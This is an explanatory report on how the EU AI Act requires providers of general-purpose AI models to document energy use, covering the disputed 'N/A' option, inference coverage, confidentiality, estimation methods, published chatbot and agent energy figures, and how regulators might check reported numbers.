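| Energy used for training | A measured or estimated amount in megawatt-hours (MWh), to at least two significant figures, or in some cases "N/A" | 1.0 × 10^2 MWh |
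| Method for the training figure | How the provider measured or estimated it, in about 100 words | None |
| Computation used for inference | The FLOP needed for a benchmark task, to at least two significant figures | 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Method for the inference figure | The task and the hardware | Generating 100,000 tokens; 64 Nvidia A100 chips |

One megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the unit on household electricity bills. In *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024) cite 51,686 kilowatt-hours for training Bloomz-7B, a small language model, and another 7,571 for fine-tuning it. Its provider would record 52 MWh for training only, or 59 MWh if fine-tuning is included.

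The form does not define "training" for this purpose. Elsewhere, its example of a training process includes later training on human preferences, so the higher figure seems the better answer. It is less clear whether to include failed experiments or the generation of synthetic data. The Commission's guidelines resolve both questions for training compute, but not for energy.

The provider also has to choose whether to count the electricity that the data centre uses for cooling and other overheads. If the servers used 100 MWh in a data centre with the 2023 global average efficiency, the total would be 158 MWh. The provider could report either number on the form, as long as it describes its method.

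### When can a provider enter "N/A"?

A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a compute or hardware provider has not given it critical information. It must then state what type of information it lacks. A start-up that trained its model in the cloud might not know how much power the servers drew, and the cloud company might not know either. In a 2023 industry survey that Ebert and colleagues cite, only 66% of data centres could track power demand by rack (a cabinet of servers) or in finer detail.

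Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, argues that this exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He criticised it as a loophole in July 2025, soon after the experts delivered the Code. In October he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

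The text gives Lagodinsky a strong case. If a model's energy use is unknown, Annex XI lets the provider estimate it from the computational resources used, which the preceding item already requires the provider to document. A provider that knows which chips it used and for how long can get a rough figure by multiplying the chip hours by the manufacturer's power rating. A company could hardly train a general-purpose model without knowing these things.

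The more natural reading of the fallback is that a provider may choose how to arrive at a figure, but must still record one. The Code's defenders could argue that a provider "may" use the fallback, which sounds optional, and that a very rough estimate could mislead the AI Office. Even on their reading, the loophole is smaller than it appears, because a signatory that enters "N/A" must still document its training compute and chip time, so the AI Office could make its own estimate.

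The Commission avoided the argument at first, telling Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy and to clarify why it could not assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, but the legislators removed that power in July.

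Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result, which is only an encouragement because the Ombudsman cannot make the Commission change the Code.

In the meantime, a signatory that enters "N/A" when it could have estimated its energy use may be in breach of Article 53(1)(a), even if it followed the Code. A rough estimate with an explanation of the uncertainty would be safer.

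### Does "energy consumption of the model" include inference?

Ebert and colleagues cite research finding that, over time, inference often uses far more energy than development. If the energy duty covers only training, the record could leave out most of a popular model's electricity use.

Ebert and colleagues read the energy item narrowly, as covering only development, and consider this a significant gap. The structure of Annex XI supports this reading, because the item is in a list of details about the model's elements and "the process for the development". Providers also have to prepare the documentation by the time they release the model, before most inference has happened. If other companies run the model on their own computers, its provider may never know how much electricity they use.

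Parliament's 2023 position included mandatory reporting of energy and resource use, but Ebert and colleagues write that the negotiators weakened the environmental provisions, particularly on inference. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, later said at an event that the negotiators had discussed AI's energy use but that "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024).

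In *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, Ebert and colleagues rely on a different part of the Act to cover inference. Articles 53(1)(a) and (b) require providers to document the technical means that other companies need to build the model into their products. Ebert and colleagues argue that this could reasonably include the computing resources needed for inference, since a company has to know how much computing power to buy. Anyone with that information could estimate the energy for a single use. To estimate the total, they would also need the number of uses, which the paper proposes that companies deploying a model disclose, perhaps monthly.

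This argument works best for models that customers download and run themselves. A customer that uses a model through an API does not need to buy chips, because the provider runs the model. The Code's form lets the provider write "N/A" under required hardware in that case. Many of the most widely used models are available mainly through APIs and their providers' own apps, so this route would miss much of the inference that matters most.

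A more direct argument for including inference is that the item on computational resources covers those "used to train the model", while the item on energy has no such limit. Legislators who wanted to cover only training could have repeated the phrase. Article 53(1)(a) also reduces the timing problem, because it requires providers to keep the documentation up to date.

The Code follows this wider reading. A footnote to the form includes energy used for both training and inference in the "energy consumption of the model". The Commission's 2026 consultation on measuring AI's energy use also covered both. The wider reading therefore has more official support, and the wording slightly favours it. But no court has ruled on it, and the arguments from the annex's structure are strong enough that a provider outside the Code could try to rely on the narrow reading.

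### What the inference figure leaves out

The Code includes inference in principle but does not require an energy figure for it. The reason given is that inference energy depends on more than the model, so the form covers only computation, which depends on the model itself.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model in the earlier example, generating 100,000 tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token:

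2 × (405 × 10^9) × 100,000 ≈ 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP

The AI Office could not tell from this how much electricity the model uses. The same calculation takes less energy on an efficient new chip than on an old one, and less per user if the provider processes many requests together. The form also does not require the number of requests, so the Office could not work out a yearly total even if it knew the energy per token.

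Comparing two models is also difficult because each provider chooses its own benchmark task. Even with the same task, a count based on 100,000 tokens would favour a model that uses little computation per token but writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. A customer would care more about the energy needed to answer a question or fix a piece of code.

Annex XI also does not require providers to document carbon emissions, water use or the location of training. Location matters because 100 MWh from a coal-heavy grid causes much higher emissions than 100 MWh from nuclear or wind power. Providers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk do not need to record energy use at all.

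### Who can see the record?

The AI Office must request the record to see it. Under the Code, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only the items the Office strictly needs at that time. National authorities can request the information only through the AI Office, and only if they need it for their own supervision, such as checking a high-risk AI system built on another company's model.

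Signatories must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. The AI Office could therefore ask in 2030 how much energy a 2026 model used, even if the provider had updated the record several times.

The form specifies who may receive each item:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training, and the method | Yes | Yes | No |
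| Computation for inference, and the method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |

The limits on what national authorities can see are not entirely consistent. Authorities see training compute only to the nearest power of ten, presumably to protect the provider's secrets, but they see training energy to two significant figures. With a reasonable guess about the chips, an official could use the energy figure to estimate the compute much more closely.

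A company that builds on the model can ask the model's provider for more information if it needs this to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the Act. It should normally get an answer within 14 days. A bank that wants to choose the chatbot with the lowest electricity use would struggle to justify its request on either ground. If it has enough bargaining power, it could still make disclosure of the figure a condition of the contract.

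Members of the public have no right under Article 53 to see the record. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation. Few developers had published such information before the duty began. Arcep (2025), the French communications regulator, cites an analysis of 754 models deployed between 2010 and early 2025. It found that 2% came with direct information such as energy or carbon measurements, another 14% came with indirect information such as the model's size, and 84% came with neither.

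### Should providers have to publish the figure?

The main argument for secrecy is that a competitor could use a model's training energy to estimate the compute, and so the cost, of the run, then compare these with the model's abilities to judge how good the developer's methods are. Article 78 also protects public and national security, in addition to trade secrets. This would matter if a record showed where a company kept its most important computers.

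These concerns are more convincing for a detailed record than for a single total. An annual or per-model figure in megawatt-hours does not identify a building. Meta published the chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which reveal about as much as the energy figure, although it had less to protect because it was releasing the weights. Providers could also publish a range, as the form already allows for parameter counts.

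Ebert and colleagues argue that confidentiality weakens public oversight and prevents the market from responding. If customers could compare models' energy use, a city government could prefer an efficient model when buying an AI service, and developers would have a reason to compete on efficiency. This is a good argument for publishing energy per task, but a weaker one for publishing training energy, which the developer has already used by the time anyone buys the model. However, the form requires an energy figure only for training.

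Grid planning is another reason to want better data, but a record for each model would contribute little to it. A grid operator needs to know where electricity demand will be and at what time of day, so figures for individual data centres are much more useful. The EU already collects these. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy and water use to a European database, from which the Commission publishes only combined figures.

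This secrecy is now the subject of a separate legal dispute. On 30 September 2026, Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, announced a filing under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information held by authorities. The newsroom objects in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that officials hold key figures for AI data centres across Europe and will not let the public see them.

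Somebody might try the same argument to get a model's energy record. A request to the Commission could succeed only if the AI Office had already obtained the record, and even then the Commission would probably refuse, citing Article 78. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### How will the Commission set a common method?

As the cooling example shows, two providers can currently report different figures for the same training run and both comply with the Code. The Commission can change this in two ways.

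The first is a delegated act under Article 53(5), which would set binding methods for measuring and calculating energy and compute. The form was drafted with one in mind, since providers have to describe their own methods only "in the absence of a delegated act". The Commission could also use the act to require an energy figure for inference, but it would have to rely on the wider reading of Annex XI, because a delegated act can explain how to calculate the "energy consumption of the model" but cannot expand what those words cover.

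The second is European standards. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for documents on, among other things, the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The Commission has made the request, but the standards bodies have not yet delivered, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Direction générale des Entreprises, part of the French economy ministry, lists a European technical report, CEN/CLC/TR 18145, as support for future standards. Unlike a harmonised standard, a technical report does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

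This work has no urgent deadline. The Commission's first progress report on these standards is not due until August 2028, according to *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 overview by the law firm White & Case. The progress report may recommend binding measures.

The Commission has paid for a study, tendered in 2024, on measuring AI's energy use and emissions. For the study, it consulted AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and their suppliers in April and May 2026. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) lists the data involved: computational resources, electricity consumption, and details of the hardware, including its location and the data centre's overheads. The Commission wanted to know whether companies could get this information. The form has an "N/A" option because they may not be able to.

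The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the consultation's results, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so, and the Commission does not appear to have published the finished study or adopted a delegated act.

### The proposed AI energy label

The study is also meant to help the Commission design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. The Commission has not decided what the label would measure. A label based on training energy would be fairly simple, but customers would learn little from it about the electricity their own use requires. One based on inference energy would be more useful, but the same model could get different grades on different chips, so the Commission would have to specify standard hardware or label each service separately.

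The Commission has already adopted a different label, for data centres. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* describes a scale from A to G for energy and water efficiency. In the April consultation version, as Jones describes it, the energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A data centre could earn a good energy grade while running very wasteful models, because PUE does not measure how much useful work the equipment does.

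An AI label would give customers information about a model's energy use for the first time under EU rules. The Commission could offer a voluntary label under the current Act, but a compulsory one would probably need new legislation, because Article 53(5) covers only how providers calculate energy use.

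## How is a model's energy figure worked out?

A developer that meters its own computers can add up the readings from a training run. Everyone else has to calculate the energy, usually from three numbers:

Training energy = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × PUE

Most developers train models on chips called GPUs, and one GPU running for an hour is one GPU-hour. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the average power per GPU, in kilowatts, gives the energy used by the servers. The average power should include each GPU's share of the server's processors, memory and fans, because a GPU cannot work without them. Multiplying by the PUE then adds the building's overheads, mainly cooling. If 1,000 GPUs run for a day at 1 kilowatt each in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the total is 24,000 × 1 × 1.2 = 28,800 kilowatt-hours, or about 29 MWh.

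*Measuring what matters* (2025), a report by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives another common version of the formula, which multiplies a GPU's power draw by the training time and a "utilization rate". This can cause errors, because utilisation in the compute formulas means the share of a chip's peak speed, and power does not fall in proportion to speed. When Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) sent more and more requests to a two-GPU server in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, its output almost quadrupled, but the GPUs' power rose by only 21%. A developer that multiplied rated power by a compute utilisation of 35% would therefore greatly underestimate the energy used.

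### Where the inputs come from

GPU-hours usually come from the software that assigns work to the machines or from a cloud company's bill. They can include time in which the GPUs made no progress. After a failure, for example, the other GPUs may have to wait or repeat work, which still uses electricity. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 2.7 hours between failures for the 16,000-GPU job that trained Llama 3.

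Power is harder to establish, because the answer depends on where the developer measures it.

| Measuring point | What the reading covers |
|---|---|
| Sensor on the GPU, which Nvidia's NVML software reads | One GPU |
| Counters in the main processor, such as Intel's RAPL | The processor and memory |
| The server's management controller, through an interface called IPMI | The whole server, including its fans |
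| Power supply or power distribution unit | The electricity going into one or more servers |
| Uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed system that protects against outages | All the computing equipment connected to it |
| Building meter | Everything, including cooling and other customers' work |

Luo and colleagues took the first three kinds of reading at once on a server running a 27-billion-parameter model. The GPUs used only 55–59% of the server's power, so a developer that read only the GPU sensors would have missed the rest. When the model worked as a coding agent, the server drew 1,406 watts on average. The two GPUs used 785 watts, the processors 333 and the memory 14. Most of the remaining 274 watts went to fans and to losses in converting the electricity. The shares will differ on other servers, and the team had no external meter to check their total. However, they cite an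 earlier study of data centres in which GPUs used a similar share, about 60%.

Software meters such as CodeCarbon turn sensor readings into a figure for a particular program, and can miss even more. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that metering only the agent's own program captured 4.7–6.1% of the energy. The model ran on the GPU in a separate program, which the meter ignored.

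Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring all the servers together to get a figure that covers all the computing equipment. EU rules already require large data centres to measure the electricity their computing equipment uses at the uninterruptible power supply or, if they have none, at the power distribution unit. This gives a reliable total, but if several customers share the equipment, the operator still has to divide that total between them.

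Developers without power measurements often estimate energy use from the GPU's rated maximum power. A GPU often draws less than its rating, but the rating leaves out the rest of the server, so the two errors partly cancel out. In Luo and colleagues' inference tests, GPUs rated at 600 watts typically drew around 400, though a large training run probably works them harder.

According to the ITU, the largest cloud operators report PUE values of 1.1 to 1.3, while traditional data centres average about 1.6. Running the same servers in a traditional data centre instead of a large cloud operator's can therefore raise total energy use by almost half.

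### A worked example from 2024

The Llama 3.1 405B run from the earlier compute example took 30.84 million GPU-hours. Each of its H100 GPUs had a rated power of 700 watts (0.7 kilowatts), according to Meta's figures in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. For the chips alone, this gives:

30.84 million × 0.7 ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

To include the servers and the building, assume 1.3 kilowatts per GPU and a PUE of 1.1:

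30.84 million × 1.3 × 1.1 ≈ 44 GWh

Meta did not publish either of the added numbers. If GPUs take 55–59% of a server's power, a GPU drawing 0.7 kilowatts implies server power of about 1.2 or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, so 1.3 is at the upper end. The calculation also assumes that the GPUs ran at their full rating throughout. The true total could therefore be somewhat lower than 44 GWh, but it is unlikely to be as low as 21.6. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that chips take less than half the power in an AI data centre, which is consistent with the 49% in this calculation.

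Meta's emissions figure seems to cover little more than the chips. The company estimated 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the run, based on the local electricity grid. Dividing that by 21.6 GWh gives 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a plausible rate for an American grid. At the same rate, 44 GWh would produce about 18,000 tonnes. Meta says it adjusted its power figure for the data centre's efficiency, but the number it lists is the GPU's standard 700-watt rating. Hugging Face's *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training* quotes Meta as saying that its estimate for the earlier Llama 2 left out cooling, the rest of the server, and the connections between GPUs.

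Meta also reports emissions of zero tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B after accounting for its renewable energy purchases. Readers can therefore learn little about energy use from an emissions figure unless the company also explains how it accounted for grid emissions and its own energy purchases.

Second-hand figures can be worse. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the training run used "over 11 GWh", about half the figure for the chips alone. It also attributed 39.3 million GPU-hours to the 405B model, but that is Meta's total for all three Llama 3.1 models. At 0.7 kilowatts per GPU, those hours would come to 27.5 GWh, so the site's two numbers are inconsistent.

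### Starting from compute alone

The hardest case for the fallback in Annex XI is one in which only the total compute is available. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the first step is to convert it into GPU-hours by rearranging the hardware-based compute formula:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

At the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the run would have taken 10.7 million GPU-hours. Real runs are slower, so the estimate depends on an assumed utilisation rate. It also depends on assumed values for power and PUE.

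| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (assumed) | 50% | 30% |
| Resulting GPU-hours | 21.3 million | 35.6 million |
| Power per GPU, with its share of the server (assumed) | 0.7 kW | 1.4 kW |
| PUE (assumed) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Training energy | 16 GWh | 75 GWh |

The high estimate is about four and a half times the low one. Both are unlikely, because each would require all three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. Values in the middle of each range (40%, 1.05 kilowatts and 1.3) give 36 GWh.

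Power is the largest source of uncertainty because it alone can double the result. If a provider knew its GPU-hours but not its power or PUE, the range for Llama would be 24 to 65 GWh. If it measured 1.3 kilowatts per GPU but had to guess the other inputs, the range would be 31 to 69 GWh, which is proportionally narrower. A provider that can spare only one engineer should probably have them measure the servers' power, because its logs normally already contain the GPU-hours.

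The assumed range for utilisation fits this run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 43% and 38% for two stages of training. The overall figure of about 35% from the earlier example is lower, and time lost to failures may explain some of the difference. Utilisation can also exceed 50%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on the same type of chip for much smaller training runs, in which fewer GPUs have to exchange results.

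The estimate also depends on knowing which chips and number format the developer used. According to NVIDIA, the H100's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, the more precise format assumed here, so an FP8 run with the same utilisation would take half as many GPU-hours. An estimate based on the FLOP total alone would have a much wider range than 16 to 75 GWh.

A provider using this fallback could enter the middle estimate, 3.6 × 10^4 MWh, on the Code of Practice's form, but the second digit would mean little. Also giving the range, in the field for the method, would be more informative.

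### What the total leaves out

Even a perfect meter reading covers only the work the developer decided to count. This choice, called the system boundary, can affect the total more than the measurement does.

**Failed and experimental runs.** ITU finds that published estimates usually leave out research and development, which can produce more emissions in total than the final training run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of the compute that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai used for research and development. If the same were true of Llama 3.1 405B, and energy use were proportional to compute, the total would be more than 176 GWh instead of 44. There is no evidence on Meta's actual share. Attributing all of a company's experiments to one model would also be unfair, since later models benefit from them too.

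A developer may use an existing model to generate training data for a new one. That is inference for the old model but also part of making the new one, so a careless developer could count the energy twice or not at all. The energy used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is easier to assign, because both change the new model directly.

**Idle machines and networking.** Large training jobs need spare machines to replace those that fail, and the GPU-hours may not include the spares. They also need switches outside the servers to connect thousands of GPUs. Server meters miss these switches, but a reading at the uninterruptible power supply would normally include them.

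**Hardware manufacture.** Factories use energy to make the chips and servers, but the model itself does not consume that energy. It belongs in a life-cycle study, which covers a product's environmental effects from raw materials to use. In Mistral AI's study of its Mistral Large 2 model, training and use accounted for 85.5% of emissions, according to TechSpot. The other 14.5% included server manufacture.

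A narrow boundary is acceptable if the developer states it. The final training run is the easiest part to define and to compare between models, while a wider figure better reflects the energy used to develop the model. Problems arise when one company reports only the final run and another reports the wider figure under the same name.

### Energy per request

The basic energy figure for inference is the electricity the machines use over a period, such as a day, divided by the number of requests they answer. The result varies greatly even for one model on one server.

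A longer answer takes more energy because a language model generates its output one token at a time. Reasoning adds tokens that the user may never see. Luo and colleagues gave their model 90 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, without extended reasoning and then with it. Reasoning raised the number of tokens per problem by 75% and the energy from about 50 to 87 watt-hours (Wh). The energy per token hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from the extra tokens.

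Batching, or processing several users' requests together, lowers the energy used per token. The server has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and requests in a batch share that work. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules as the load rose from one to 16 requests per second (3,600 joules make one watt-hour).

At these rates, a 400-token answer would take about 0.33 Wh on the quieter server and 0.10 Wh on the busier one. It would take 3.3 Wh at the rate in the mathematics tests, where the server handled only one request at a time. Those tests used the same model and server but different tasks, so batching may not explain the whole gap.

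Benchmark designers therefore have to choose between comparability and realism. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two benchmarks that measure GPU energy. AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, so that every model faces the same conditions. ML.ENERGY runs requests in batches, as a commercial service would. The paper also reports that two measurement approaches differed sixfold on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, at about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. A customer who compared one model's score on the first benchmark with another's on the second could easily choose the less efficient model.

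### The companies' figures for chatbots

Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI each published a figure for chatbot use in the summer of 2025. Elsworth and colleagues measured Google's figure on the company's own machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave its figure in a blog post. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents the results of its life-cycle study.

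Researchers have produced newer estimates. A 2026 Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled the energy use of the most advanced models running in an efficient, large-scale service. Ostrovsky gives an estimate for free chatbots.

| Source | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt | Whole servers, idle machines and cooling, but not training |
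| OpenAI, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh for an average query | Not stated |
| Mistral AI, July 2025 | 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer | Electricity and hardware manufacture |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2026 | 0.31 Wh for the median query, with half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 | A modelled service, not one company's meters |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | About 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message | A share of the energy used to develop the model |

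Google's figure is the best documented of those from companies. Its engineers measured electricity at the machines' power supplies, added the data centre's overheads and divided by the number of prompts. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh per prompt, the processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and overheads for 0.02 each. Google would have reported 0.10 Wh for the same product in the same month if it had counted only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centres.

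The figure is also a slightly unusual median. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. It chose this method because a few very demanding prompts would distort an ordinary average. The method makes sense for describing typical use, but the demanding prompts still use electricity, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Google's total consumption and could greatly understate it.

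Such figures also go out of date quickly. Google says energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier. But Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's total electricity use reached a record in 2025, because its AI infrastructure grew faster than its data centres became more efficient.

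Mistral's study covers more of the environmental impact but does not give an energy figure. The company reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months, along with water and mineral consumption. Its figure of 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent per answer can't be reliably converted into watt-hours. At ITU's example emission rates for electricity, the result would be 23 Wh on the French grid and 1.4 Wh on the Polish one, and both would be too high because some of the carbon comes from making the hardware. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because no reliable life-cycle data exists for GPUs.

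The emissions figures are not comparable either. Google reports 0.03 grams per prompt, about a fortieth of Mistral's figure, but it subtracts the effect of its clean energy purchases. Without that adjustment, the electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt would produce about 0.08 grams. The remaining difference could come from the models, the length of the answers, the electricity grids or the hardware, and the published numbers are not detailed enough to separate these.

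Estimates for an ordinary chatbot question agree fairly well, at about 0.2 to 0.6 watt-hours. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that several prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed inefficient conditions, such as little batching of requests.

### Why agents use so much more

An agent may call a model dozens of times to carry out one instruction. Luo and colleagues measured the energy this uses on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Each task took about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, roughly 3,500 times Google's figure for a median prompt. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same model did when serving many chatbot users.

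The agent had the server to itself, so no batching was possible. It also had to process a growing history of its own work at each step. While it ran tests or other commands, the GPUs were mostly idle, but the rest of the server kept drawing power. A commercial service would share its servers among many agents, which should reduce the energy per task considerably. But the leading commercial models are probably much larger than this 27-billion-parameter one, so 830 Wh is not a safe upper limit for them.

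Outsiders have to estimate the energy use of closed models. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated 170 kilowatt-hours in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290.

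The token counts come from logs and should be accurate, but the energy per token is an assumption because Anthropic has not published a figure. About 96% of the tokens were "cache reads", in which the model reuses stored results from text it has already processed. Hausfather assumed that a cache read uses 10% of the energy of new input, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices, and tested values from 1% to 25%. Prices are a weak guide to energy use because they also reflect competition and the cost of chips.

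Couch (2026) used a similar method in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* and estimated a median of 41 Wh per Claude Code session, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather. Most of this gap comes from how the two men use the tool. Couch's median session involved 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's around ten million, so their estimates per million tokens were close, at about 69 Wh and 60 Wh respectively. This similarity does not confirm the rate, because both estimates rely on similar assumptions. Because sessions can differ so much in token use, a single figure "per session" would be of little use to a customer.

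Sustainable AI Group published its *CLEER Dashboard* in September 2026 to improve the energy-per-token estimates. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on open models with known hardware. It matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar performance and estimated its energy use from their measured power. The dashboard covers chat and agent sessions, and includes servers, idle capacity and cooling. It uses the same token count for every model, so a model that needs twice as many tokens to finish a task will appear more efficient than it is.

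Measuring energy per completed task would solve that problem, but an agent can finish a task and get it wrong. Panigrahy and colleagues therefore propose a different measure:

Energy per successful goal = energy used for all attempts ÷ number of goals achieved

In one example, an agent failed twice at a logic problem and succeeded on the third attempt. The three attempts used 487 joules and 21 model calls. Reporting energy per call would give about 23 joules, and reporting only the successful attempt would give 159 joules, about a third of the total.

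Tests of the measure covered 11,621 goals and eight models. In six of 14 comparisons, the model that used the least energy per goal was not the one that used the least per *successful* goal, because it gave too many wrong answers. Agents usually needed more energy per success than a single call to the same model, in one case 51 times as much. On a calculation task, the agent needed far less because it used a calculator, while the single call usually got the answer wrong. The tests ran on fairly small machines, so the results are better evidence for the method than for how much energy a commercial agent uses.

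Research on agents' energy use is at an early stage. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) notes that most studies still count energy per token or per request, and *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review from November, describes agentic AI's energy consumption as "largely unexplored". Measuring energy per successful goal also requires a way to check success. This is straightforward for code that must pass tests, but much harder for a research report or a business plan, where two customers might disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

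## Can anyone check a reported energy figure?

Checking an energy figure can mean redoing the provider's arithmetic, verifying its inputs, or judging whether the result can be compared with another company's. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the figure will be wrong if the provider starts from a false number of GPU-hours. Two providers' accurate figures may also not be comparable, because they can cover different things.

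If a provider's documentation gives the GPU-hours, the power per GPU and the PUE, an official at the AI Office can check the arithmetic in a few minutes. Outsiders can do the same only if the provider publishes those inputs, because the documentation is confidential.

### A plausibility test

The AI Office can also compare the energy figure with the model's training compute. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed each operation takes:

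700 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 0.71 × 10^-12 joules, or 0.71 picojoules

For the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, that gives:

(3.8 × 10^25) × (0.71 × 10^-12) ≈ 2.7 × 10^13 joules, or about 7.5 GWh

A provider that reported less than 7.5 GWh for such a run would need to explain the figure. This minimum assumes that the chips never waited for data and that the rest of the server and the cooling used no electricity, so real runs use much more. The low estimate for this run in the previous section was 16 GWh, so even a reported figure of 12 GWh should prompt questions.

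There are several innocent explanations for a low figure:

- **Lower precision.** In the FP8 number format, the H100's peak speed doubles, and the minimum falls to about 3.7 GWh.
- **Other chips.** A newer chip may do more operations per joule, so the AI Office has to recalculate the minimum for each type of chip.
- **A power cap.** Operators can limit a chip's power, which usually slows it by a smaller percentage. If a cap of 500 watts slowed the H100 by 10%, the minimum would be 5.9 GWh.

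The test is much better at finding large errors than moderate ones. A provider that confused kilowatt-hours with megawatt-hours would fail it. A provider that counted only the chips' energy use in the Llama run would report 21.6 GWh and pass, although the best estimate of the total is about twice as high. A provider that understated its compute and its energy by the same proportion would also pass. To catch that, the AI Office would have to check the compute separately, using the number of parameters and training tokens.

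The AI Office can also use reported energy to check reported compute. Suppose a provider reports 40 GWh and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the compute threshold for systemic risk. At the efficiency estimated for Llama 3.1 405B, that much compute would need only about 10 GWh. The provider may have used inefficient machines or included its failed experiments in the energy total, but it may also have understated its compute. An energy figure could therefore help the AI Office find a model that should have been subject to the incident duty.

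### What evidence could an auditor use?

A plausible figure can still be false. To check the inputs, an auditor would need records from the time of the training run, and each kind of record has gaps.

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | The power of each GPU over time | They omit the rest of the server, and the provider keeps the files |
| Job records | Which GPUs worked on which task, and for how long | They contain no power readings, and the provider decides which jobs belong to the model |
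| Cloud invoices | The GPU-hours that another company charged for | They rarely settle how much electricity the work took, and may cover idle machines or several projects |
| Electricity meters | The electricity that reached a group of servers or a building | They cannot separate one model from other work on the same equipment |
| EU data centre reports | A site's energy use over a year | They say nothing about individual models or about sites outside the EU |

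The evidence is stronger in combination, especially if it comes from different companies. Suppose a cloud company's invoice shows 2 million GPU-hours, and the meter for that group of servers shows 2.6 GWh. Dividing the energy by the GPU-hours gives 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, which is plausible for a server with H100s. If the provider had recorded 1.4 GWh, the result would be 0.7 kilowatts, the power rating of the chip alone, and the auditor would suspect that the provider had left out the rest of the server.

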